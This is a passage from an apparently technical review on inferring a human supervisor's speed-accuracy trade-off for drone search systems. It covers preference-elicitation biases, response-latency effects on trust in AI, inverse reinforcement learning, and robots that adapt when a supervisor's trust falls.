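In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (2012, reprinted from 1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic showed that people can reverse their preference when asked to match two options instead of choosing between them. In one problem, a road safety programme would cut yearly deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and a cheaper one would cut them to 570 for $12 million. When people chose between the programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

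The more expensive programme prevents 70 more deaths for an extra $43 million, or about $610,000 each. Most choosers acted as if preventing a death was worth more than that, but nearly all the matchers acted as if it was worth less. An analyst who saw only one group's answers would have confidently reported that group's trade-off between money and lives.

This is the prominence effect, in which people give more weight to the attribute they see as most important when they choose than when they match. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that judgements of how strongly people prefer one option behave like choices, while ratings fall between choosing and matching. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* attributes the difference to the purpose of the task. People who have to separate two options look for a reason to prefer one, which the most important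 attribute provides, while people who have to make the options equal pay more attention to the other attributes.

For a rescue supervisor, the prominent attribute is probably accuracy, so choices should give a lower λ than indifference questions. The supervisor might say that a 12-minute search would need 82% accuracy to match a 20-minute search with 90%, which makes λ equal to 1. Offered the 12-minute search at 84%, they might still choose the slower one, which implies that λ is below 0.75. Asking for more choices would not reveal the problem, because they would all be biased toward accuracy.

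The experiments don't establish which answer is the supervisor's true preference. A cautious system could ask at least one question of each kind and assume λ lies between the answers. If the gap is wide enough to change how the drones fly, the system could show the supervisor both answers and ask which one to follow. This step takes more of the supervisor's attention, so it suits a briefing before the mission better than the middle of a search.

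### Anchors and preferences made on the spot

People's answers also stay close to whatever number they see first. Tversky and Kahneman showed this in 1974 by spinning a rigged wheel of fortune before asking people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. A slider that starts at 0.5 probably pulls answers towards 0.5 too.

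Clare and colleagues avoided this by offering only on/off choices, but those don't let a supervisor express an intermediate λ. Another remedy is to ask whether the supervisor would wait ten seconds for an extra point of accuracy, then twenty, and so on until they refuse, and later to start from ten minutes and work down until they accept. The gap between the two stopping points shows how much the starting number affects this supervisor's answer. Averaging the two should cancel some of the effect, though the high and low starting numbers may not bias the answers equally.

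Many decision psychologists think that people often construct a preference while they answer. If so, these distortions are harder to correct, because the supervisor may have no settled λ for the questions to measure. This view fits Sheridan's doubts about precise objective functions and Beattie and Baron's exception, where people with no experience of a scale based their answers on the ranges they were shown. A supervisor who has never had to think about a point of image-recognition accuracy is in much the same position.

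The supervisor's first answers may be the least reliable. Before asking, the system could replay a fast search and a careful search of the same area, with the missed casualties marked, so that the numbers in its questions refer to something the supervisor has seen. It could also repeat an early question at the end to check whether the answer has changed. The system could then treat the answers as a prior and revise it during the mission.

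The system could also let people decline to choose. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) extends the logistic model to four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared. In this model, people are more likely to call two options incomparable when the objectives conflict more strongly, as speed and safety may for a self-driving car. Many existing methods discard such answers as noise. But speed and accuracy conflict between any two searches on the frontier, so if the supervisor calls two of them incomparable, the system learns that the supervisor finds that choice hard, but hardly anything about λ. The extended model is also harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that for any model that meets their requirements, a program fitting it can settle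 on a poor solution.

### When people take slowness as a sign of quality

The formulas count time only as a penalty, but people also use it to judge how good an answer is. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In two of them, participants imagined they worked in university admissions or in sales, and received predictions about students or products. Some were told the predictions came from a colleague, and others were told they came from an algorithm. Each prediction came with a description of its speed, such as "immediately" or "after a long pause".

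People judged the colleague's slow predictions more accurate than fast ones, but the algorithm's slow predictions less accurate. The effect for algorithms was small in both studies. In a later study with real incentives, people were also more willing to rely on an algorithm's sports predictions when it had made them quickly. Efendić and colleagues explain that slowness suggests effort in both cases, but because people think prediction is hard for a human and easy for an algorithm, they treat only the human's effort as a sign of quality.

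This explanation allows for the opposite result when people think a task is hard for a machine, and some studies find it. The title of Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, states one such result. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people write short texts or give advice with help from GPT-4o. The assistant waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before starting each answer, then wrote at the same pace for everyone.

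| Wait before the answer began | Thoughtfulness, out of 7 | People who noticed a delay (writing / advice) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 | 29% / 24% |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 | 61% / 73% |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 | 80% / 83% |

People rated answers that arrived after 2 seconds as less thoughtful than those after either longer wait, and as less useful than those after 9 seconds. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% attributed it to the assistant thinking, while 14% suspected a technical problem. The wait had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the information, how many prompts they sent or how often they copied the text.

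The type of conversation matters too. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had people talk aloud to virtual reality characters that replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Longer delays made the experience worse, especially beyond four seconds. Having the character touch its chin and say "Hmm, let's see" helped, but a loading icon made no significant difference.

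Beliefs of this kind can distort an estimate of λ. Suppose the system offers the 12-minute search at 84% and the 20-minute search at 90%, and the supervisor chooses the slower one. The system infers that λ is probably below 0.75. But if the supervisor assumes that the slower search is really about 93% accurate, they expect nine extra points for the eight extra minutes, and their λ could be as high as 1.1. A supervisor who takes slowness as a sign of trouble would cause the opposite error. Showing how often each kind of search has been right should help, if the supervisor believes the figures.

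### What a comparison of two answers leaves out

In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous AI models a question and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site sometimes reused an answer the same model had already given to the same question, deciding at random when to do so. A new answer streamed onto the screen as the model wrote it, typically taking 4.3 seconds. A reused one typically appeared in full within 0.3 seconds.

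Reusing an answer lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote (one that wasn't a tie) by about 26 percentage points, although the site's designers had expected faster answers to have an advantage. Chen and colleagues also found 265 texts that had received decisive votes both when streamed and when shown all at once. The same texts won 57% of these votes when streamed and 29% when shown all at once. Voters also called them superficial or incorrect more often when they appeared all at once.

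People may still dislike waiting. Chen and colleagues also looked at 324,029 conversations in which both answers were streamed, and used busy periods at the model providers to separate the effect of delay from that of harder questions. Answers that took longer did not detectably gain or lose votes. The plausible effect of doubling the time ranged from a 5.4-point loss to a 1.4-point gain in an answer's chance of winning. But doubling the wait made visitors about 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question, which 23% did on average. Most of that loss came in the slowest fifth of conversations. Delays also made people less likely to continue in another dataset of 4.4 million ChatGPT replies, where nobody was voting.

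The logistic model shows why a vote can miss this cost. The choice depends on

U_A − U_B = (accuracy of A − accuracy of B) − λ × (time of A − time of B)

If both answers take 30 seconds longer, the difference in time stays the same, so the predicted vote doesn't change, however much the person hates waiting. Even when only one answer is slow, the voter has usually waited for both before choosing, so the vote can't save any time. A system that learned λ from such votes might conclude that a user doesn't mind waiting, or even prefers slow answers because they arrive in a more convincing way.

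A comparison can measure the value of time only if the choice determines how long the person will wait. For the drones, the system should ask which search the supervisor wants for the next ten blocks and state the total time each would take. An AI assistant could ask before answering whether the user wants a reply now or a more careful one in a minute. It can also infer the user's preference from whether they carry on after a slow answer.

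### Learning from many comparisons

Since 2025, several research groups have built systems to learn a balance between objectives from comparisons, but most have tested them on simulated people. *LEMUR* learns from several "teachers" who weigh goals such as speed and energy use differently. The teachers are preset profiles that follow the logistic model the method assumes, so the results show that it can recover preferences of that kind. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025), the teacher compares two stretches of behaviour under weights that the system supplies. A robot can learn from these comparisons what counts as good driving under any given weights, but not which weights a particular supervisor holds.

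*PersonalizedRouter* (Dai, Feng and You, 2025) comes closer to that problem. Its router learns from each user's past interactions which AI model suits them, and some of its simulated users differ in how they trade answer quality against cost. It beat the best existing method by about 16% with 1,000 simulated users and by about 6% on a small set of data from real people. The real data are better evidence that such differences exist and that a program can learn them. But cost here means the price of computing, and a user who would accept a worse answer to save money might not do so to save time.

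The largest body of real choices comes from Arena, a public website that asks visitors to vote between two anonymous answers. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) fitted a logistic model to 115,396 of these votes, using accuracy scores from 0 to 10 that another AI model had given each answer. With style held equal, an average user would pick the higher-scoring answer only 57% of the time when the scores were 10 and 7, but 73% of the time when they were 7 and 3. People care much more about avoiding a bad answer than about perfecting a good one, and a single weight on accuracy would not capture that difference.

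Users also seemed to differ a great deal. In the model's estimates, 16% of them put no weight on accuracy, while someone at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. Fradkin and colleagues treated each vote as if it came from a different person, so some of the spread may come from one person wanting different things on different days. Errors by the AI model that scored the answers may add to it. A voter who can't tell that an answer is wrong would also appear to put no weight on accuracy.

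Fradkin and colleagues used simulated users drawn from the fitted model to test how quickly a system could learn one person's tastes. After 40 comparisons, a router had closed 58% of the gap between using only the question and using perfect information about the user's tastes. Someone who uses an assistant every day could plausibly make that many comparisons, but it is far too many for a supervisor in the middle of a search. Estimating λ alone should take fewer, because the router had to learn many tastes at once, including ones for tables, links and emoji. Fradkin and colleagues also mention a method by Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) that picks informative pairs and needs only a few comparisons to estimate a new user's weights.

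The study could not measure how long users waited, so its model contains no λ. This matters for its main result because the best router asks ten AI models for an answer and shows the user the one they should like most. The chosen answer would beat the best single model's answer 65% of the time, but users would have to wait for all ten. When the router had to pick a model in advance, using tastes learned from 40 choices, its win rate fell to 53%. An impatient user might still prefer that smaller gain because it requires waiting for only one answer.

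## Inferring the trade-off from what the supervisor does

A supervisor in the middle of a search may have no time for questions, but they also give evidence about λ when they approve alerts, turn down recommendations, lower a drone or call off the search. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such actions to estimate a preference. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting from the behaviour and looking for a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell introduced the problem in 2000, but economists had already been working on nearly the same one, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

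### One refusal and one acceptance

Bhat and colleagues used a Bayesian form of the method in their trust experiments, and the same steps work for speed and accuracy. Suppose the choice is again between a 12-minute search with 84% accuracy and a 20-minute search with 90% accuracy, and the system recommends the faster one.

The system first needs candidate weights, written here as exchange rates. This example uses only two to keep the arithmetic short: λ = 0.54 points per minute for a supervisor who cares more about accuracy, and λ = 1.1 points per minute for one who cares more about time. Each has a prior probability of 0.5.

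Next, the logistic choice model from the previous section predicts the probability, q, that each kind of supervisor would choose the faster search if given no advice. With a rationality coefficient β of 0.5, q is about 0.3 for the first kind and 0.8 for the second.

The supervisor has seen the recommendation, though, and may simply follow it. Under the acceptance rule from the trust experiments, a supervisor with trust t accepts with probability t + (1 − t)q and refuses with probability (1 − t)(1 − q). If trust is 0.6, the first kind of supervisor refuses 28% of the time and the second kind 8%.

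Finally, the system multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance, under that candidate, of what the supervisor did. It then rescales the results to sum to 1, as it would after any choice. After a refusal, the first candidate gets 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14 and the second gets 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, so the first candidate's new probability is 0.14/0.18, or 78%.

| Supervisor's response | Trust | Chance if λ = 0.54 | Chance if λ = 1.1 | Probability that λ = 0.54 afterwards |
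|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.6 | 28% | 8% | 78% |
| Accepts | 0.6 | 72% | 92% | 44% |
| Refuses | 0.9 | 7% | 2% | 78% |
| Accepts | 0.9 | 93% | 98% | 49% |

The system in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* uses the mean of the updated distribution as its estimate. Here the mean starts at 0.82. At a trust of 0.6, a refusal lowers it to 0.66, while an acceptance raises it only to 0.85.

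### Why acceptances reveal so little

In this model, people refuse only when they have made up their own minds, but they may accept because they agree or because they trust the system. The more they trust it, the less an acceptance reveals about their preferences. It takes about five acceptances to cancel out one refusal at a trust of 0.6, and about 24 at 0.9.

Higher trust makes refusals rarer, but each one is just as informative, because the factor (1 − t) is the same for both candidates and cancels out when they are compared. In the Michigan experiments, people accepted about 36 of the adapting adviser's 40 recommendations, so most of the evidence about their preferences in each mission probably came from four or five refusals.

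A system that underestimates the supervisor's trust can infer too much from their acceptances. If trust is 0.9 but the system assumes 0.2, then after ten consecutive acceptances it would put the probability of λ = 0.54 at about 0.2%, when the correct figure is 37%. It would then recommend fast searches with high confidence, and the supervisor would probably accept those too. The Michigan participants rated their trust after every site, which helps to prevent this error, but few supervisors would put up with that during a real search.

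The system can avoid the problem by sometimes offering both searches without recommending either. The supervisor then has no advice to follow, so choosing the faster search lowers the probability of λ = 0.54 to 27% instead of 44%. This works best in quiet moments because the supervisor has to think about the choice.

The inference also depends on the rationality coefficient, β. If the system set β to 2, a single refusal would raise the probability of λ = 0.54 to more than 99%, so one accidental refusal could decide the estimate. At β = 0.1, the same refusal would raise it only to 56%. An engineer who doesn't know how consistent the supervisor is can include several values of β among the candidates and let the system update their probabilities too.

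### Corrections and early stopping

A correction can give more information than a yes or no. If the supervisor lowers a drone from 60 metres to 40, adding four points of accuracy and five minutes, that suggests a λ below 0.8. If going down to 30 metres would have added one more point and four more minutes, stopping at 40 suggests a λ above 0.25. A single correction can therefore set both an upper and a lower limit on λ, provided that the supervisor knew roughly how each altitude would affect accuracy and time.

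Bhat and colleagues describe a system by Yuan and colleagues in which a supervisor who knows the goal corrects a group of robots, and the robots infer the goal from the corrections. The supervisor chooses each new correction based on what the robots seem to have understood. Corrections meant to teach can be more informative than ordinary ones, but they may exaggerate the supervisor's preference.

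A lack of corrections is much harder to interpret. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) studied people who watched several robots and could control only one at a time. A person may have wanted to help two robots and chosen the one in more trouble, so a learning method that treats every robot left alone as needing no help can be wrong. Swamy and colleagues therefore treated each choice as a comparison, assuming that the chosen robot seemed more worth controlling at that moment than the others.

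They also had their program learn from people only while there were few robots, because someone who can't watch every robot will miss some that need help. The program then used what it had learned to choose which of twelve robots a person should control. In a simulated navigation task, twelve people did significantly better with this help than when they chose for themselves. A drone system could likewise give more weight to corrections made when the supervisor could see everything.

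Stopping a search early is evidence of a high λ. If the supervisor calls the drones back when another minute would have added half a point, λ is probably above 0.5. But the supervisor may instead have heard that survivors were calling from another street. People can also plan a careful search and then lose patience once it is under way. Hyperbolic discounting describes this pattern, in which people give waiting now much more weight than the same wait later. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines how such discounting changes what an observer can infer. The system would have to decide whether to use the supervisor's λ from before the search or during it.

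### How long a choice takes

The time a supervisor takes to choose is also informative. Suppose the drift-diffusion model describes the choice between two searches, and the drift v now represents how strongly the supervisor prefers one of them. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), this model gives the ordinary logistic choice model if the observer ignores time. Choices alone reveal only the product of v and the threshold z, so the observer can't tell a strong preference from a careful decision.

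For example, two supervisors might each choose the faster search 88% of the time. One has v = 1 and z = 1 and takes 0.76 seconds on average. The other has v = 0.5 and z = 2 and takes 3.05 seconds. The second supervisor's preference is half as strong, but they choose just as consistently because they think for longer.

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) applies this idea to an experiment in which people chose between rewards at different times. Using response times improved predictions and changed the estimated preferences. The method works best for short, uninterrupted choices. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) allows a fixed time for taking in the question before the decision begins, but a supervisor's delays usually vary. A supervisor who answers the radio halfway through a choice may look undecided when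 they aren't.

### Learning from the supervisor's own work

If the supervisor sometimes does the task by hand, the system can measure how fast and accurate they are. Byeon, Jin and colleagues, in *Human-Automation Interaction for Assisting Novices to Emulate Experts* (2021), did this with people landing a simulated drone with a joystick. They assumed the pilot was minimising a weighted sum of eight quantities, including speed, tilt and distance from the landing pad, and estimated the weights from the pilot's flying.

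The expert was told to fly as stably as possible, because a safe landing matters more than a quick one, so the expert's weights partly reflect that instruction. The method assumes that each novice flies perfectly according to their own idea of the task. A novice who hits the pad too fast because they can't control the joystick would therefore seem to want a fast landing.

This did little harm because the system scored each novice's flights by the expert's weights, not the novice's, and adjusted the drone's controls until the scores improved. The five novices with this help landed safely more often as the experiment went on, while five others without it stayed at about the same level. A system meant to learn what the novices wanted would have needed to separate their wishes from their lack of skill.

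### Ability, carelessness and changes in the task

A supervisor's accuracy depends on both their ability and their preference, so we can't infer the preference from accuracy alone. In the drift-diffusion model, a supervisor who is 88% accurate has a λ of 0.18 if their ability v is 1, but 0.71, about four times as high, if v is 2. The more able supervisor could have gained more accuracy from the same extra time, so if they chose to stop at 88%, they must value time more.

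Measuring decision time solves this problem if the model is right and the supervisor has found their best threshold. At 88% accuracy, λ is about 0.135 divided by the mean decision time in seconds. The less able person takes 0.76 seconds and the more able one 0.19, which gives the two values above. *Systematic Parameter Reviews in Cognitive Modeling* makes the general point that researchers who analyse speed and accuracy separately can miss the trade-off between them.

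Even then, the system has to measure only the time spent deliberating. If the more able person needs another 0.3 seconds to press a key and the system counts that as deliberation, it will estimate λ at 0.28 instead of 0.71. For decisions that take minutes, this error would be trivial.

A careless supervisor can look like one who values two options equally. Suppose the supervisor chooses the 12-minute and 20-minute searches equally often. Their λ may be exactly 0.75, which makes the two equally good, or they may be clicking without reading. To tell which, the system could offer a search that saves the same eight minutes but loses 20 points. With β = 0.5, an attentive supervisor whose λ is 0.75 would choose it about once in a thousand times, while a careless one would still choose it half the time.

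A change in the task can also look like a change in the supervisor's preferences. When fog halves v from 1 to 0.5, a supervisor with a λ of 0.18 should accept 66% accuracy. If the system doesn't know about the fog and considers only accuracy, it will estimate λ at 0.71. Measuring time as well corrects this error, but not every error of this kind. For someone who wants as many correct answers per second as possible, λ does rise from 0.33 to 0.60 when the gap between images shrinks from two seconds to one, although their goal hasn't changed. A system that stores 0.60 as a fixed preference will rush them when the gaps are longer again.

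### Goals and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer who sees only behaviour can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make. They model a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour with all the person's skills and biases. Even if the observer can predict the person's behaviour perfectly, every possible reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

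For example, a supervisor who always slows the drones over collapsed buildings may value accuracy and act sensibly. They could also value speed and reliably do the opposite of what would achieve it. They could have no preference and slow the drones out of habit, or enjoy slow drones for their own sake. All four explanations predict the same actions, so watching for longer doesn't show which is right.

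Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, and find that the explanation from habit is among the simplest because it only has to describe the behaviour. An explanation that reverses both the goal and the planner is hardly longer than the original. They conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is probably more complex than the one from habit, because it has to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language.

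The observer therefore needs assumptions about what counts as a sensible goal or a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These can't come from observation alone. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree on them.

When estimating λ, we can fairly safely assume that the supervisor prefers more accuracy and less delay, other things being equal. This rules out the strangest explanations of the supervisor's behavior, but it doesn't let us distinguish a preference from a modest mistake, such as the excess caution in the reward-rate experiments. If a person acts on a λ of 0.18 when 0.33 would earn the most, a machine that takes over the job should use 0.18 if the caution is a preference and 0.33 if it is a mistake.

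### Assumptions that restore an answer

Some ambiguity about the reward remains even when the observer knows what kinds of mistakes people make. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed three standard assumptions about behaviour: that people act perfectly, that they choose better actions more often, or that they seek reward while keeping their behaviour varied. Under each assumption, the ambiguity is harmless if the system uses the estimated reward in the same environment, but the reward is not guaranteed to work in a new one.

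Suppose a supervisor keeps sending drones to a ridge because it gives a clear view. A system could infer a reward for a clear view or a reward for being on the ridge, since both produce the same flights in that valley. In another valley, where trees cover the ridge, the second reward would still send the drones there, where they would be useless.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fits this result. Barnes and colleagues estimated route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. Their system recommended routes for the same kinds of journey that had supplied the data. A drone system would have far less data and might have to work in places where it had never observed the supervisor.

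The model of behaviour also has to be nearly right. Skalse and Abate found that slightly wrong assumptions about how much people discount the future, or about what their actions lead to, can cause very large errors in the estimated reward. A supervisor who skips a second look may value the two minutes it saves, or may not be thinking about the half-hour a ground team will lose to a false alarm. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which the errors shrank as the model of behaviour became more realistic.

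Rawat and Rust list several assumptions that, alone or in combination, can narrow the answer to a single reward. The examples below apply them to the drone search.

| Assumption | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The person's beliefs are correct | The supervisor knows how much accuracy a slower search adds | A supervisor who underestimates the gain seems impatient |
| One action has a known value in every situation | Pausing the drones costs time and nothing else | The supervisor also uses pauses to rest |
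| The person has the same goals in two sufficiently different environments | The system watches the supervisor over desert and over forest | The supervisor wants more accuracy in forest |
| People with the same goals plan over different periods | One supervisor plans ten minutes ahead and another an hour | The two supervisors want different things |
| A few numbers describe the reward | Only accuracy and time matter | The supervisor minds misses more than false alarms |

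Predictions can be good even if these assumptions are false. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly but is generally not what the person wants. A better test is whether the estimate still predicts the supervisor's choices after the terrain or the deadline changes.

The preferences of supervisors who are new to the job are also harder to infer, because their behaviour changes as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves that an observer can recover a learner's preferences to within a certain error if the learner makes noisy choices that favour better actions. But the proof requires the learner to know exactly how good each action is, which beginners don't. The observer also needs to see the learner try some of the worse actions. If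 a supervisor has never tried a slow search, for example, the system has little evidence of how much they would dislike one.

### Wanting a machine to act differently

Even a perfect estimate of how people do a task might not show how they want a machine to do it. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*. The trade-off was mainly between arriving quickly and keeping a safe margin.

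In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile course. In the second, they rode as passengers in automated cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out jerky steering so that the students wouldn't recognise their own driving. They also scored each style for defensiveness, using measures such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed through turns.

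On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four driving tasks. On each task, between 80% and 93% chose the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The style they preferred correlated strongly with the one they believed was theirs (0.86), but that belief correlated only weakly with how they had actually driven (0.40).

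The preference for defensive driving was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on another the students' average choice was more aggressive than their own driving. The students chose from only four styles, so some may have wanted one that they never saw. The analysis also counted several choices from each student, which makes the result look more certain than a sample of 15 people can justify. Still, the experiment shows that how someone drives can be a poor guide to how they want a car to drive them.

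Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021) reports a similar finding from a later study at Florida Atlantic University, in which 352 people described their own driving. Most wanted a self-driving car to drive like them, but less aggressively. Because the study relied on self-description, the comparison is with the style people believe they have. The result differs slightly from that of Basu and colleagues, whose student participants mostly wanted the style they thought was theirs. Sajednia, Akash and colleagues, in *Investigating Users’ Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, add that the preferred style depends on the scenario and on how much the person trusts the car.

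People may want a machine to be more cautious than they are themselves, because they can't intervene as quickly as they could if they were in control. A bored supervisor may also rush their own work without wanting the drones to rush. The system should therefore learn mainly from how the supervisor responds to the drones' searches, and treat the supervisor's own work as weaker evidence.

### Observations that separate the explanations

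Experimenters can separate ability from caution by changing each one. In *Distinct mechanisms mediate speed-accuracy adjustments in cortico-subthalamic networks*, people judged the direction of moving dots. The experimenters varied the clarity of the motion and asked for either speed or accuracy. They then fitted a drift-diffusion model in which clarity affected the drift and the instruction affected the threshold. The model accurately predicted the spread of response times in all four conditions. But the experimenters built this division into the model, and someone in a hurry may also look less carefully, which would lower the drift.

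A drone system could do something similar in quiet periods by showing the supervisor recorded images with known answers, some clear and some blurred, under different time limits. The table shows what to expect from a supervisor who usually decides quickly and is often wrong.

| Explanation | Clear images with known answers | No time limit | "Would you wait longer for a more accurate search?" |
|---|---|---|---|
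| Values time highly | Quick and usually right | Still quick | No |
| Finds the usual images too hard | Quick and usually right | Still quick, because looking longer barely helps | Yes, if the drones can get better images |
| Isn't paying attention | Often wrong | Often wrong | May well say yes |
| Was working to a deadline | Quick and usually right | Slower and more accurate | Yes, once the deadline has passed |

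No single column separates all four explanations. The first two lead to the same behaviour in both tests, so only the question distinguishes them. The answer may be biased, as any stated preference may be, but it only has to show which explanation is more likely, not give an exact λ.

The best time to ask the supervisor a question is often just after a refusal, because refusals are rare and change the estimate of λ a lot. The system could ask whether the supervisor wanted a more careful search in general or knew something about this particular block. If the reason was specific to the block, the system should not change its estimate.

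## Using a loss of trust as the signal to change

A system can also adapt without estimating λ. It monitors for signs that the supervisor's trust is falling, tries other settings when it detects them, and keeps those under which trust recovers. The engineer needs no formula for the supervisor's preferences and no model of how altitude or flying speed affects accuracy. However, falling trust indicates only that something is wrong, not what, and it is often a late sign.

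### Estimating trust from interventions

Xu and Dudek built systems like this for robots that follow a visible boundary, such as a coastline or the edge of a road. Software steers the robot using camera images, and a person can take over at any time. Xu's thesis, *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (2016), describes the most developed version.

Its program represents trust as a number from 0 to 1 and updates it every three seconds. It first makes a prediction from the robot's performance:

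predicted trust = previous trust + a + b × performance + c × change in performance

Performance here depends on how often the software produces a steering command. The program fits a, b and c to each person, then corrects its prediction of trust based on what the person did. Taking over the steering is evidence of low or falling trust, unless the person was only directing the robot to a new boundary. People could also press a button to report that their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and the display regularly prompted them to do so.

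In a test with 46 people, the estimates differed from people's own ratings by about 0.14. The program's predictions of whether someone would intervene were correct 73% of the time.

Some evidence supports watching the supervisor as well as the machine. Xu found that trust was more closely related to how often people intervened than to the software's own record of its failures. Similarly, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, found that people tied their trust more to their own actions than to the robot's performance. But personality and a general tendency to trust mattered even more in Xu's data. The same number of interventions can indicate different levels of trust in different people, so the program needs training data from each person.

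### Small changes and wider searches

Hussein and colleagues describe an earlier system by Xu and Dudek in which the size of the loss of trust determined how much the robot changed. After a small loss, the controller adjusted its parameters in small steps. After a large loss, it compared different configurations and modes of operation to find the one the person would trust most. A drone that adapted this way tracked boundaries significantly better than one that did not.

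The 2016 version handles learning and lost trust separately. When the supervisor takes over, the program looks for settings that would have produced the supervisor's steering, and moves the robot's settings part of the way towards them. After a loss of trust, the robot slows down and steers more smoothly until trust recovers. Xu intended this to limit damage and to make the robot look hesitant, so that the supervisor would step in sooner.

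The 46 people, nearly all of whom worked or studied in robotics, supervised a simulated drone. Each tried three versions, all of which learned from corrections. One version did not respond to lost trust. When trust fell, a mild version slowed to 80% of normal speed, and a strong version slowed to 60% and smoothed its steering more. The display gave no notice of the slowdowns.

On average, both versions that slowed down covered more of the boundary and needed less manual steering than the one that did not. People also rated them as more collaborative. They trusted the mild version most and the strong one least, and many found the strong one's slowness and delayed reactions frustrating. None of the differences on individual measures was significant. When Xu ranked the versions, the mild one came first overall, significantly so for collaboration and trust combined (p = 0.003) but not for coverage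 and workload (p = 0.06).

Twelve of these people then rode in a self-driving off-road vehicle around a one-kilometre gravel course. They finished sooner and reported more trust with the mild version than without it, but neither difference was clear with so few people. The passengers chose the vehicle's normal speed, which may explain why they finished sooner with a version that sometimes slowed down.

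A good fixed setting can be hard to beat when conditions are stable. In an earlier experiment, 15 people compared drone controllers that learned from corrections with one that an expert had tuned in advance. The fixed controller ranked first along a highway and a forest path, though not significantly ahead of the better learning version. The learning versions ranked higher along a winding coastline, where the drone had to keep changing how it steered, though again not significantly.

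### Trying behaviours until one is acceptable

Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha use a simpler measure of trust in *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation*. Each command has a weight between 0 and 1. The robot adds that weight to its score if it completes the command without interruption and subtracts it if the supervisor interrupts. An interruption might count for less if the robot was slow than if it had hurt someone.

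The robot keeps a behaviour whose score reaches +5 and rejects one whose score falls to −5. After a rejection, it returns to the rejected behaviour that lasted longest and makes the smallest change that produces a new behaviour, choosing at random if there are several. The search is a random walk through the possible behaviours. The score restarts from zero with each new behaviour.

The test used a simulated robot that drove between two points in a town. It could choose from 20 speeds and 20 distances to keep from obstacles, which made 400 combinations. The supervisors were also simulated. One cared about speed and interrupted 95% of the time if a trip took more than 15 seconds, but only 5% of the time if the robot hit something. Another cared about safety and interrupted with the percentages reversed. The third interrupted 95% of the time in either case.

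With the speed-focused supervisor, the robot tried an average of 20.3 behaviours before it found an acceptable one, and in one trial it tried 126. Each rejection takes at least five interruptions, so the average trial contained at least 96 interruptions. In 64% of trials, the robot happened to start with an acceptable behaviour, which lowered these averages. The other trials needed about 55 attempts on average. The robot probably had little to guide its search, because this supervisor interrupted almost every slow trip after 15 seconds, whether the robot was slightly or far too slow.

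In *Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric*, Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha (2014) reduced the number of attempts by letting the robot reuse earlier searches. After a random walk, the robot stores the behaviours it rejected, how long each one lasted, and the behaviour that finally worked. When it later rejects similar behaviours after similar times, it switches directly to the stored solution. The table shows the average number of behaviours tried in 500 trials with each kind of supervisor.

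| Simulated supervisor | Random walk only | With stored cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wants speed | 20.3 | 1.6 |
| Wants safety | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Wants both | 27.0 | 1.8 |
| One of the three, chosen at random | 14.6 | 1.6 |

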